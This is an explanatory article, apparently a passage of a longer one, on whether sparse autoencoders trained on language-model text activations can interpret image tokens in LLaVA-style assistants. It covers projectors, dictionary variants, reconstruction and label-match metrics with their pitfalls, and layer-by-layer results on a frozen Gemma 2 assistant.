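# Applying language-model sparse autoencoders to image tokens in LLaVA-style assistants

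## Image tokens, projectors and text-trained dictionaries

LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, is a design for chatbots that answer questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a small trained map, the projector, converts them into inputs for a language model trained on text. A sparse autoencoder helps people study a language model by rewriting its internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. People can name many of these directions, such as one for talk of the sea and another for clothing.

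Researchers have published thousands of sparse autoencoders trained on the text activations of open language models. Because a LLaVA-style assistant contains a language model, some researchers have tried these autoencoders on its image tokens, the vectors that represent the picture. If the autoencoders work on image tokens, anyone can use their English labels to see how the language model represents an image, but otherwise the labels will be misleading.

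### From pixels to an answer

When a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach, the vision encoder first cuts it into square patches. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that learned by matching images with their captions, and the 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. A 336-by-336-pixel image therefore gives a 24-by-24 grid, or 576 patches. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image tokens, gives the same figure for LLaVA-1.5. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 256 patches. The encoder outputs one vector per patch, but it mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sand may carry some information about the dog.

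The language model cannot take these vectors as they are, because it expects word embeddings: the vectors it looks up for each word or piece of a word. The projector converts one kind into the other. In the original design, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, it is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the vision encoder, $Z_v$ holds the patch vectors and $H_v$ holds the resulting image tokens. Each image token has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, but it matches no entry in the vocabulary and need not lie near any word's embedding.

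The assistant then lays the image tokens in a row with the embeddings of the question, and the language model processes the whole row as if it were text. At every position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds it on:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately. The model turns the final residual stream at the last position into probabilities for the next word, and repeats this process until the answer is complete.

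"Image tokens at layer 12" refers to the residual stream at the image positions, which by that depth is the projector's output plus everything the earlier layers have added. A good fit at layer 12 may therefore be due to the projector or to the language model itself.

### Two training stages

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two steps, keeping the vision encoder fixed throughout. The first step trained only the projector matrix $W$, using 595,000 images with captions. Each example asked for a brief description of the image, with the caption as the correct answer. The second step, visual instruction tuning, trained both the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. A text-only GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and lists of object positions.

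Both steps have the same objective. For an image $X_v$, a question $X_q$ and an answer made of the words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, training raises

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for whichever weights are free to change. Only the words of the answer count towards the loss. The image positions have no target of their own, and no term rewards an image token for resembling a word embedding or for producing text-like activations in the layers above. Liu and colleagues describe the caption stage as aligning image features with the word embeddings. That is a fair account of the aim, but what the procedure optimises is the answer. Any image token that leads to the right words will do, however odd it looks beside text.

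LLaVA-1.5 changed the original model's recipe more than its design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the projection matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution to 336 pixels and enlarged the second training stage to 665,000 examples. In their step-by-step comparison, the two-layer projector increased the score on the MME perception benchmark from 1323.8 to 1355.2 and accuracy on the GQA question set from 46.8 to 47.3 per cent. The gains were modest, and several interpretability studies have gone back to the plain matrix because it is easier to reason about.

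A more important choice is whether to train the language model at all. Visual instruction tuning changes the language model's weights in a tuned assistant such as LLaVA, whereas a frozen assistant keeps the original weights and trains only the projector. Freezing is a smaller handicap than one might expect. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, reports that training only LLaVA's projection layer was enough for the chat demonstration, given longer training.

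The frozen design goes back to *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), in which Merullo, Castricato and colleagues introduced a method they called LiMBeR. Two systems from 2021, Frozen and MAGMA, had already fed images to a pretrained language model, but both also trained the image encoder, and MAGMA added trainable layers to the language model. Merullo and colleagues trained only a single linear layer between a fixed image encoder and a fixed GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, using image captions for 15,000 steps. They wanted to test whether text and image models organise concepts similarly enough for a linear map to convert one model's representations into the other's.

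Training only the projection mostly worked. In captioning and visual question answering, versions with more trained parts were not consistently better and were often worse. The encoder's pretraining also mattered. CLIP was trained on full captions, an NF-ResNet on image categories, and BEiT on filling in masked patches, with no language. All three passed on visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, but BEiT had trouble with exact categories, like telling a hippo from an elephant.

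This evidence concerns the language model's output. A correct caption shows that the model could use the projected vectors by the time it wrote a word. Captions alone don't show whether the vectors already looked like text on entry or the layers converted them along the way. Interpreting the layers in between requires a record of what text looks like at each of them, which a sparse autoencoder provides.

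### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an encoder and a decoder act on an activation $x$ as follows:

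$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The vector $f(x)$ has many more entries than $x$, but nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose features are active. The remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

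Training sets accuracy against brevity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The common variants differ in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity.

The ReLU version sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, multiplied each strength by the length of its decoder column before summing. Without this weighting, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its columns to match. The L1 penalty is also known to reduce the strength of features that should be active.

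JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty counts the active features regardless of their strength. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Lieberum and colleagues had to train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

Top-K keeps the K largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained with K set to 50, then replaced Top-K with a fixed threshold chosen so that 50 features are active on average over text.

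The choice between Top-K and fixed thresholds matters for image tokens. A strict Top-K dictionary returns K features for any input, even random noise. With fixed thresholds, the number of active features can vary with the input, so it gives some indication of how well the dictionary fits that input. However, the thresholds were set on text. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and they scaled the activations during training to even this out. If image tokens have much larger norms than text tokens at the same layer, more features may cross their thresholds for that reason alone.

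Features start out as numbered directions with no names. To name a random sample of 768 features, He and colleagues collected the 20 text passages that activated each one most strongly, then had GPT-4o describe the pattern and grade its consistency from 1 to 5. About 10 per cent of the features showed no discernible pattern, and a manual check of a subset gave a similar result. The website Neuronpedia publishes descriptions of this kind for public dictionaries.

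A label of this sort summarises the feature's strongest responses to text, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable for weak ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. An image that activates a feature weakly may have little to do with its label, which was written without using any images.

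### The public dictionaries

Training dictionaries for a whole model takes a lot of computing power, so most work on image tokens relies on two public suites. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 sparse autoencoders in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text, and the project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope, from a group centred on Fudan University, has 256 autoencoders, with two sizes at each of four sites in each of 32 layers. The residual-stream dictionaries matter most here.

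| Suite | Language model | Version | Layers covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | base | all 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | base | all 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34 | 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | instruct | 9, 20, 31 | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | base | all 32 | 32,768 and 131,072 |

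Some Gemma layers also have dictionaries of other sizes, up to about a million features. A later release, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

The table does not include Vicuna, LLaVA's own language model. Researchers who want ready-made dictionaries therefore tend to build a new LLaVA-style assistant on Gemma or Llama, and their findings about it may not hold for LLaVA.

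Nearly every dictionary comes from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, whereas assistants usually start from the instruct version, which has been trained further to follow requests. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, for example, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) froze the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B and read it with dictionaries from the base version. They call the dictionaries perfectly aligned with the unchanged language model, which is a little too strong because instruction tuning had already changed the model before any images were involved.

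The mismatch seems to be mild on text. Lieberum et al. had the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with reconstructions to see how much worse it became at predicting the next token. Dictionaries trained on the base model did only slightly more damage than dictionaries trained on the instruct model. The base dictionaries did less well on reconstruction alone, and Lieberum et al. guess that instruction training adds some chat-specific features that matter little for prediction. He et al. ran a similar test on 4,000 chat histories and found no significant loss of quality, except at the last layer. At layer 15 the damage was smaller in the instruct model than in the base model (0.090 against 0.162), which they attribute to an easier task rather than a better fit.

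### Why reuse them for images?

The obvious attraction of a text-trained dictionary is that its features already have labels. If one trained a new sparse autoencoder on the vision encoder, somebody would have to name its features by looking at pictures. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that this is ambiguous, since a feature that fires on photographs of dogs might stand for dogs, for one breed, or for something the dogs are doing. A dictionary for the vision encoder also cannot show how the language model uses the picture after the projector.

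The second argument is cost, and it is weaker than its advocates claim. Kravets and colleagues reject further training of existing dictionaries as prohibitively expensive, citing Gemma Scope's computing bill and an estimated half a million requests to a language model to relabel the features for Gemma 2 2B alone. But the computing bill was for a whole suite trained from scratch. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) adapted a base-model dictionary for Mistral-7B to its chat version with 5 million tokens of text, and the result was about as good as a dictionary trained on 800 million. The relabelling objection is stronger, because features can drift during further training, and Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the adapted ones were still as interpretable.

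Reusing a text-trained dictionary is scientifically interesting because it records what the language model represented when it had processed only text. Venhoff and colleagues call this a snapshot of the model's features. If an image token breaks down neatly into entries from that dictionary, the assistant is representing the picture with concepts the language model already had. A dictionary trained on image tokens from the start could not show this, because it would learn whatever directions best fit the image tokens.

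### Two encouraging results from 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only text as training data, but some features fired on relevant images. For example, the feature for written mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it. This remains the most striking reason to think that text features might describe pictures.

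The Claude 3 Sonnet result is weaker evidence for LLaVA-style assistants than it looks. The dictionary was trained only on text, but the model could already take images, so its own training could have aligned images with words before the dictionary was fitted. In an assistant with a frozen language model, that model has never learned from images, and a small projector has to do all the alignment. The study also used hand-picked example images and examined only one layer. Finally, a feature can fire correctly on a photograph even when the dictionary misses most of what is in the activation.

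Kissane and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model changes and the kind of input stays the same. They trained dictionaries on the middle layer of base and chat models from three families, then used each dictionary on the other model in its pair. The swap worked well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. In the Mistral chat model, next-token prediction was almost exactly as good with the base dictionary's reconstructions as with those from the chat model's own dictionary.

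The failed transfers are more informative about images than the successful ones. The dictionaries did not transfer to Gemma v1 2B, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. Transfer therefore depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Visual instruction tuning is another round of fine-tuning, on less familiar inputs, and success with chat models does not show how large a change it makes.

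The swapped dictionaries also failed on a small class of tokens, under 1 per cent of the total, whose activations were abnormally large. Most were start-of-text markers and line breaks. In the Qwen chat model, every one was either a start marker or within the first ten positions. Most of the tests excluded these tokens, which is reasonable for text but might be less safe for images. Venhoff and colleagues place 256 image tokens directly after the start marker, and if many of those had unusually large activations, filtering would remove the tokens under study.

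Most importantly, the chat experiments used only text tokens. An image token comes from a different network and may enter the language model at a point in embedding space that no word has ever occupied. An assistant whose language model was kept frozen tests only this change of input, apart from any difference between the base and instruct models, while one whose language model was tuned also tests a change of weights. Both 2024 studies also examined only the middle of the network, whereas Venhoff and colleagues later found the misfit mainly in the early layers.

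A failed transfer between chat models also doesn't rule out success with images. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied dictionaries from Gemma v1 2B to an image assistant built on that model. Kissane and colleagues had seen transfer fail in the same model family, but pictures of dolphins still activated a layer 12 feature labelled as terms for ocean animals and their habitats.

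## What reconstruction error, feature counts and label matches can show

If a text-trained dictionary fits an image token, the reconstruction should be close to the original vector, the number of active features should be typical of text, and the labels of the strongest features should describe the picture. Researchers measure these separately, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. A stricter test, routine for text, is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. All four measures come from work on text, where a dictionary's inputs resemble its training data, and some give odd results on images.

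### Reconstruction error and the length of image tokens

Venhoff and colleagues measure reconstruction error at each layer as the average squared distance between the image tokens and their reconstructions:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of image tokens and $x_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$ in layer $l$. Kravets and colleagues use the same formula. Neither study divides the result by the size of the vectors, so comparisons between images and text are hard to interpret.

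Suppose a text token has a squared norm of 100 and a squared error of 10, while an image token has a squared norm of 2,500 and a squared error of 250. The error is 10 per cent of the squared norm in both cases, so the dictionary fits the two tokens equally well in relative terms. The raw error is 25 times larger for the image token because its vector is five times as long, so a graph of raw error would make the image token look badly misaligned.

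A fivefold difference in length is at the low end of published measurements. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, compared the image tokens leaving the projector with the text embeddings of four assistants:

| Assistant | Mean norm, image tokens | Mean norm, text embeddings | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 | about 1,370 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 | about 4,370 |
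| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 | about 32 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 | about 33 |

The last column shows how much larger the raw error would be for image tokens than for text tokens if the relative fit were identical. For LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of vector length across image tokens is 45.58, more than the mean, so some vectors must be extremely long. These few can dominate an average of squared errors. The gap in length between image and text tokens also persisted through the language model's layers in an assistant that Li and colleagues trained using the LLaVA-1.5 design.

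Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. worked with other assistants, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and did not publish the token norms. Norms may also depend on the training recipe. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), a study of frozen language models, found that some tokens had massive norms, that these were larger for images and other non-text inputs than for text, and that norms grew during training. In another of its training set-ups, the non-text tokens had no massive norms. The only safe course is to measure the norms in each assistant.

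Language models of this kind rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP step, so those steps depend on the direction of a token's vector and hardly at all on its length. The dictionary takes the residual stream before that rescaling. An image token could therefore be ordinary input for the next layer but have a length far outside the range on which the dictionary was trained.

A token's length also affects how quickly its direction changes. Each layer adds an update whose size depends little on the length of the vector it is added to. An update of length 5, at right angles to the token, turns a text token of length 10 by about 27 degrees but an image token of length 50 by less than 6. Li and colleagues call this representational inertia, and they found that image tokens turn slowly, as expected, in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL. If image tokens fit a text-trained dictionary only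 in later layers, their length may explain part of the delay.

### Fraction of variance unexplained

The usual remedy for differences of scale is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is one minus the FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average vector every time. On inputs unlike its training data, a dictionary can do worse than that and score above 1.

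FVU is stricter than error as a share of the squared norm. Suppose image tokens have an average squared norm of 2,500, of which 2,000 comes from a shared offset, leaving a variance of 500. An error of 250 is then 0.1 of the squared norm but gives an FVU of 0.5. FVU is the better measure of whether the dictionary can tell one image token from another. It also depends on the choice of average, so a study should say whether it took $\bar{x}$ over image tokens alone or over image and text tokens together.

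A low FVU doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, four types of dictionary each explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the Top-K type recovered 43 per cent. The dictionaries had learned the common directions and approximated the rest.

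### Counting active features

Activation density is the share of a dictionary's features that are active on an average token:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{d_{SAE}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i)\|_0$$

Here $d_{SAE}$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $\|f(x_i)\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $f(x_i)$. Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. call this quantity "sparsity", although a higher value means a less sparse token.

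Densities are easier to interpret as counts of active features. After training a projector to suit the dictionary, Kravets and colleagues found a density of 0.0048 for text and 0.0042 for a set of sketches, clip art and other unusual images. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size they used for Gemma 2, those densities correspond to about 79 and 69 active features per token, a small difference. A density of 0.05 would mean more than 800 active features, too many for a short description of an image patch.

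A high density of active features can come from vector length alone, because JumpReLU thresholds are the same for every input. For example, a feature with a threshold of 8 and an encoder output of 2 is inactive. If the encoder has no bias, making the input vector five times as long raises the output to 10 and activates the feature, even though the vector's direction has not changed. Every other feature whose original output was above a fifth of its threshold would also be active.

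Real features typically activate not far above their thresholds. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured the thresholds of a Gemma 3 27B dictionary at layer 31. On text, the median active feature was only 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6 per cent of active features were within 10 per cent of it. An input vector several times longer than those from normal text is well outside that range.

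Unfamiliar directions have a similar effect. Training on text keeps most features inactive on text, but it doesn't control how they respond to other vectors. An image token may overlap slightly with thousands of encoder directions at once. If its vector is also long, many of the corresponding features will cross their activation thresholds.

A strict Top-K dictionary activates the same number of features on every token, so a poor fit can appear only in the reconstruction error or in which features activate. A flat density curve from such a dictionary is not evidence of a good fit. Interpreting the curve therefore requires knowing which activation rule a published dictionary uses at test time.

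Low density is not always a good sign either. A vector close to zero activates almost no features and also has a small raw reconstruction error, so a projector could improve both numbers just by shrinking its outputs. Similar counts also do not imply the same features, since a text token with 79 active features and an image token with 69 may have none in common.

### Putting the reconstruction back

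Reconstruction error treats every direction in the activation as equally important, but the language model may depend heavily on the part that the dictionary misses. Splicing the reconstruction into the model tests this, and two summaries of the resulting loss on the next words are common:

$$\Delta L = L(\hat{x}) - L(x), \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}{L(0) - L(x)}$$

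$L(x)$ is the normal loss, $L(\hat{x})$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L(0)$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Loss recovered tends to overstate a dictionary's quality, because the baseline, zeroing a whole layer, is so destructive. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for a 16,384-feature JumpReLU dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With about 19 active features per token, the dictionary recovers 93.9 per cent of the loss, but the loss still rises by 0.45. That rise multiplies the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by nearly 1.6. With 38 active features, the dictionary recovers 96.2 per cent and the loss rises by 0.28.

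For an assistant, the natural version of this test replaces only the image tokens and measures the loss on the words of the answer. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report it. The denominator would then be how much the picture lowers the loss, so if the model can answer the question without the picture, $L(0)$ and $L(x)$ are almost equal and the percentage is meaningless.

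A small rise in loss might also mean only that the model uses few of its image tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that fewer than 7 per cent of image tokens carried recognisable meaning tied to the image at any layer, and suggests this is why assistants often do well after a random selection of their image tokens is removed. A dictionary could reconstruct most of the tokens in such a model badly without making its answers much worse. A more informative test would splice only the tokens that cover the object being asked about, or use questions that depend on small details.

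### Do the labels fit the picture?

The label match rate is the measure closest to what most people want to know. Venhoff and colleagues ran the dictionary on every image token and discarded features that were active on more than 5 per cent of their images or more than 0.5 per cent of the text behind the labels. They then took the three strongest remaining features for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the image. A layer's match rate is the share of images for which the answer was yes. Kravets and colleagues also counted one good label out of three as a match, but they used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

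The frequency filters are sensible, since a feature that is active on nearly every image carries little information about any particular one. But in a collection where one photograph in ten shows a person, the 5 per cent limit would remove a feature that detected people perfectly and keep one that fired at random on 4 per cent of images.

Accepting any one of three labels makes chance matches more likely. If an irrelevant label has a probability $p$ of seeming to fit an image, and the three labels are independent, the chance of at least one match is

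$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

This is 27 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 and 49 per cent when $p$ is 0.2. Such values of $p$ are plausible for broad labels such as "outdoor activities" or "descriptions of people". Interpreting a match rate of 50 per cent therefore requires knowing the rate for irrelevant labels.

Label matches also depend on the model used to judge them. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to decide whether short text descriptions fitted image patches, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. This is fairly good agreement but leaves room for a fair number of errors, and Venhoff and colleagues describe no such check on GPT-4o. Krojer and colleagues also found that the judge was inconsistent when given whole sentences, so they gave it only single words, whereas labels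 for dictionary features are usually phrases.

Even a true match covers very little of the image, so the match rate can be high even if the features on most of the 256 image tokens are meaningless. The three features are chosen by their strongest activation on any token, and these activations tend to come from the same few tokens. In an assistant with a CLIP encoder, Kravets and colleagues found that about five different tokens per image supplied the top activations across all the layers, compared with about nine for another encoder, DINOv2.

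Match rates are also hard to compare between layers because the kinds of labels change with depth. Early layers of a language model have many features for particular words, and a label like "the word 'of'" cannot match any photograph. Later layers have more features for topics, so the match rate could rise partly because more of the labels describe things a picture can show. Lenient matching cannot explain such a rise if it is equally lenient at every layer.

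### Labels outside the text they came from

Feature labels can fail even on text alone. Karne tested this with Serbian, which can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet without changing the wording or meaning. For each of 300 sentences, Karne selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or grammar. If the labels were right, those features should also be active on the Serbian versions.

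At layer 53, the features missed 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases but 30.1 per cent of Serbian sentences. They missed 34.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6 per cent in Latin script, a difference that cannot be due to meaning. The gap between languages was much smaller at layer 16, where the features missed 14.8 per cent in English and 21.0 per cent in Serbian. Karne notes that the comparison somewhat exaggerates this gap, because the features had to work in English and Russian to be selected.

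The errors in this study are all misses, in which a feature does not fire even though its concept is present. If image tokens cause the same kind of failure, the match rate will understate how much of the picture the model represents. Karne did not test the opposite error, in which a feature fires on an image unrelated to its label, and that seems the greater danger for images. The Serbian result shows that a label can be accurate on the text that produced it but unreliable on text with the same meaning in another alphabet, and images differ from the original text much more than that does.

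### Good scores from random networks

Two other studies test whether the usual scores show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K dictionaries on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a label for each sampled feature, then used the label to judge which highlighted words had activated it. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the random and trained networks had similar label scores and similar reconstruction scores. Label scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise at every position.

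The likely explanation is that features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, which made them easy to label. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single words in later layers, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns stayed at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.79 for reconstruction, against 0.85. The two kinds scored about the same, 0.73 and 0.72, on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

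How much this matters for image tokens depends on the type of dictionary. Heap and colleagues point out that if data consist of sparse combinations of directions, multiplying them by any matrix gives data of the same kind. A linear projector is a matrix, so a dictionary trained on its outputs could find tidy, nameable features that come from the vision encoder, whatever the projector had learned. The same worry applies to a dictionary that has been adapted to image tokens.

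An unchanged text-trained dictionary is less vulnerable, because its directions and labels were fixed before it was applied to images. A random projector would be very unlikely to map pictures of dogs towards the direction labelled "dogs". Matches between labels and images are therefore better evidence than reconstruction scores, if they occur clearly more often than chance.

### Controls for a strong study

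The most useful control, and the easiest, is to show the judge the labels from one image together with a different image. The match rate on these shuffled pairs reflects lucky guesses, broad labels and a lenient judge, so only the excess over it counts as evidence. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report this control. Karne's study shows why it is useful, because even unrelated English and Russian sentences shared 13 per cent of their combined active features on average, against 39 per cent for sentences with the same meaning. Kravets and colleagues have a partial substitute in their ordinary projector, which the same judge scored about a third as high on average as the specially trained one, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the higher score.

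Random directions provide a baseline for the other measures. A researcher can replace each image token with a random vector of the same norm and record the FVU and the density. If real image tokens do no better than the random vectors, the dictionary has found no structure in them. If the dictionary was trained or adapted on image tokens, the comparison should also include a version with random feature directions, trained on the same data, as Korznikov and colleagues did for text.

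A text baseline is needed because dictionaries are imperfect even on text. Venhoff and colleagues used a good one. For each image, they wrote a text-only prompt containing the reference answer followed by the question, so that the language model received the relevant facts in words, and applied every measure to that prompt too. Comparing the image and the prompt at the same layer also accounts for the shift from word-like to topic-like labels. The prompt doesn't match the image perfectly, because an answer about the colour of a car, for example, leaves out everything else in the photograph.

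Finally, a study should rescale a copy of each image token to the typical norm of text tokens at that layer, run the dictionary on the copy, and report the results with and without rescaling. If the density falls to normal and the FVU improves, the original misfit was largely due to the difference in norms. The rescaled copies must not be fed back into the model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that shrinking the image tokens inside a model made its visual understanding worse, whereas Li and colleagues improved most benchmark scores of a Llama-based assistant by adding a normalisation step before training. Apparently, an assistant can learn to use image tokens with smaller norms, but shrinking them after it has been trained on larger ones harms its performance.

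## Layer-by-layer tests with a frozen language model

An assistant with a frozen language model is the simplest case for these measures, because image training does not change the model that the dictionaries describe. Venhoff and colleagues built such an assistant on Gemma 2 2B and found that the dictionaries fitted its image tokens only from about two thirds of the way through the network. Kravets and colleagues then trained nine combinations of vision encoder and language model. They found the same late fit with Gemma 2, but with Llama 3.1 8B the dictionaries did not fit the image tokens at any layer.

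### A working assistant with one trained matrix

Venhoff and colleagues trained only a single matrix connecting CLIP ViT-L/14 to the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B. They used LLaVA's caption stage, then trained for three epochs on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction set. The matrix maps 1,024-dimensional vectors to 2,304-dimensional ones, so it has about 2.4 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the language model.

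The benchmark scores matter because the layer-by-layer results would mean little if this assistant could not use its pictures. The most informative benchmark is POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Assistant | Trained parts | MME perception | MME cognition | GQA | POPE accuracy | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
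| Venhoff et al., Gemma 2 2B | projector | 920 | 291 | 39.6 | 72.6 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA 7B | projector, language model | 832 | 244 | – | 69.2 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | projector, language model | 1,506 | 302 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 61.8 |

Venhoff and colleagues describe their assistant as comparable to the original LLaVA. That is fair for the short factual tests, although their assistant had the advantage of the larger LLaVA-1.5 instruction set. It did worse on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, with the largest gaps in complex reasoning (52.5 against 66.1) and detailed descriptions (35.4 against 44.2). LLaVA-1.5 scores much higher on nearly every test. Still, their assistant's 72.6 per cent accuracy on POPE shows that the image tokens give the language model real information about which objects are present.

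### Convergence around layer 18

The study applied a Gemma Scope dictionary at each of the 26 layers. It measured reconstruction error and activation density on 5,000 examples, and label matches on 1,000. The 5,000 examples came from the instruction set used to train the projector, so the results describe the fit on the kinds of image the projector was trained on. For the label matches, Venhoff and colleagues left out features that were active on too many images or texts.

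They took the same measurements on their text-only prompts, in which the reference answer replaces the picture. They also measured reconstruction error and density on the text tokens that follow the image in the assistant's prompt. They left those tokens out of the label test because a question such as "What colour is the dog?" would activate dog features even without the picture.

Image tokens do not have this problem, because they come before the question and tokens cannot attend to later ones. If an image token activates a feature for dogs at layer 18, the information must have come from the image.

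For image tokens, reconstruction error and the number of active features were high in the early layers and fell with depth, while the label match rate rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

The strongest evidence is that the measures agree. As Venhoff and colleagues recognise, error and density alone could show only that an input is unfamiliar, whereas labels give some indication of what it represents. The fall in raw error is also more impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues point out that residual-stream vectors in models of this type tend to grow with depth, which by itself would increase the squared error.

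The measurements indicate that, from around layer 18, the dictionaries handle image tokens much better and some of the strongest features describe the picture. The paper's claim that image representations are "fully mapped" onto language features by that layer goes further than this evidence. The match rate requires only one suitable label among three per image, and the error may still be large even though it has stopped falling.

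Venhoff and colleagues also conclude that the later layers are more naturally aligned with the vision encoder's outputs than the early ones, but they did not test this directly. The dictionary at layer 18 receives those outputs only after the projector and all the earlier layers have changed them. The early layers may therefore be translating the outputs, which would make them essential to the alignment rather than an obstacle to it. One could test this by training a projector that feeds directly into a middle layer, or by running the later dictionaries on the projector's raw output.

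### Nine combinations and one exception

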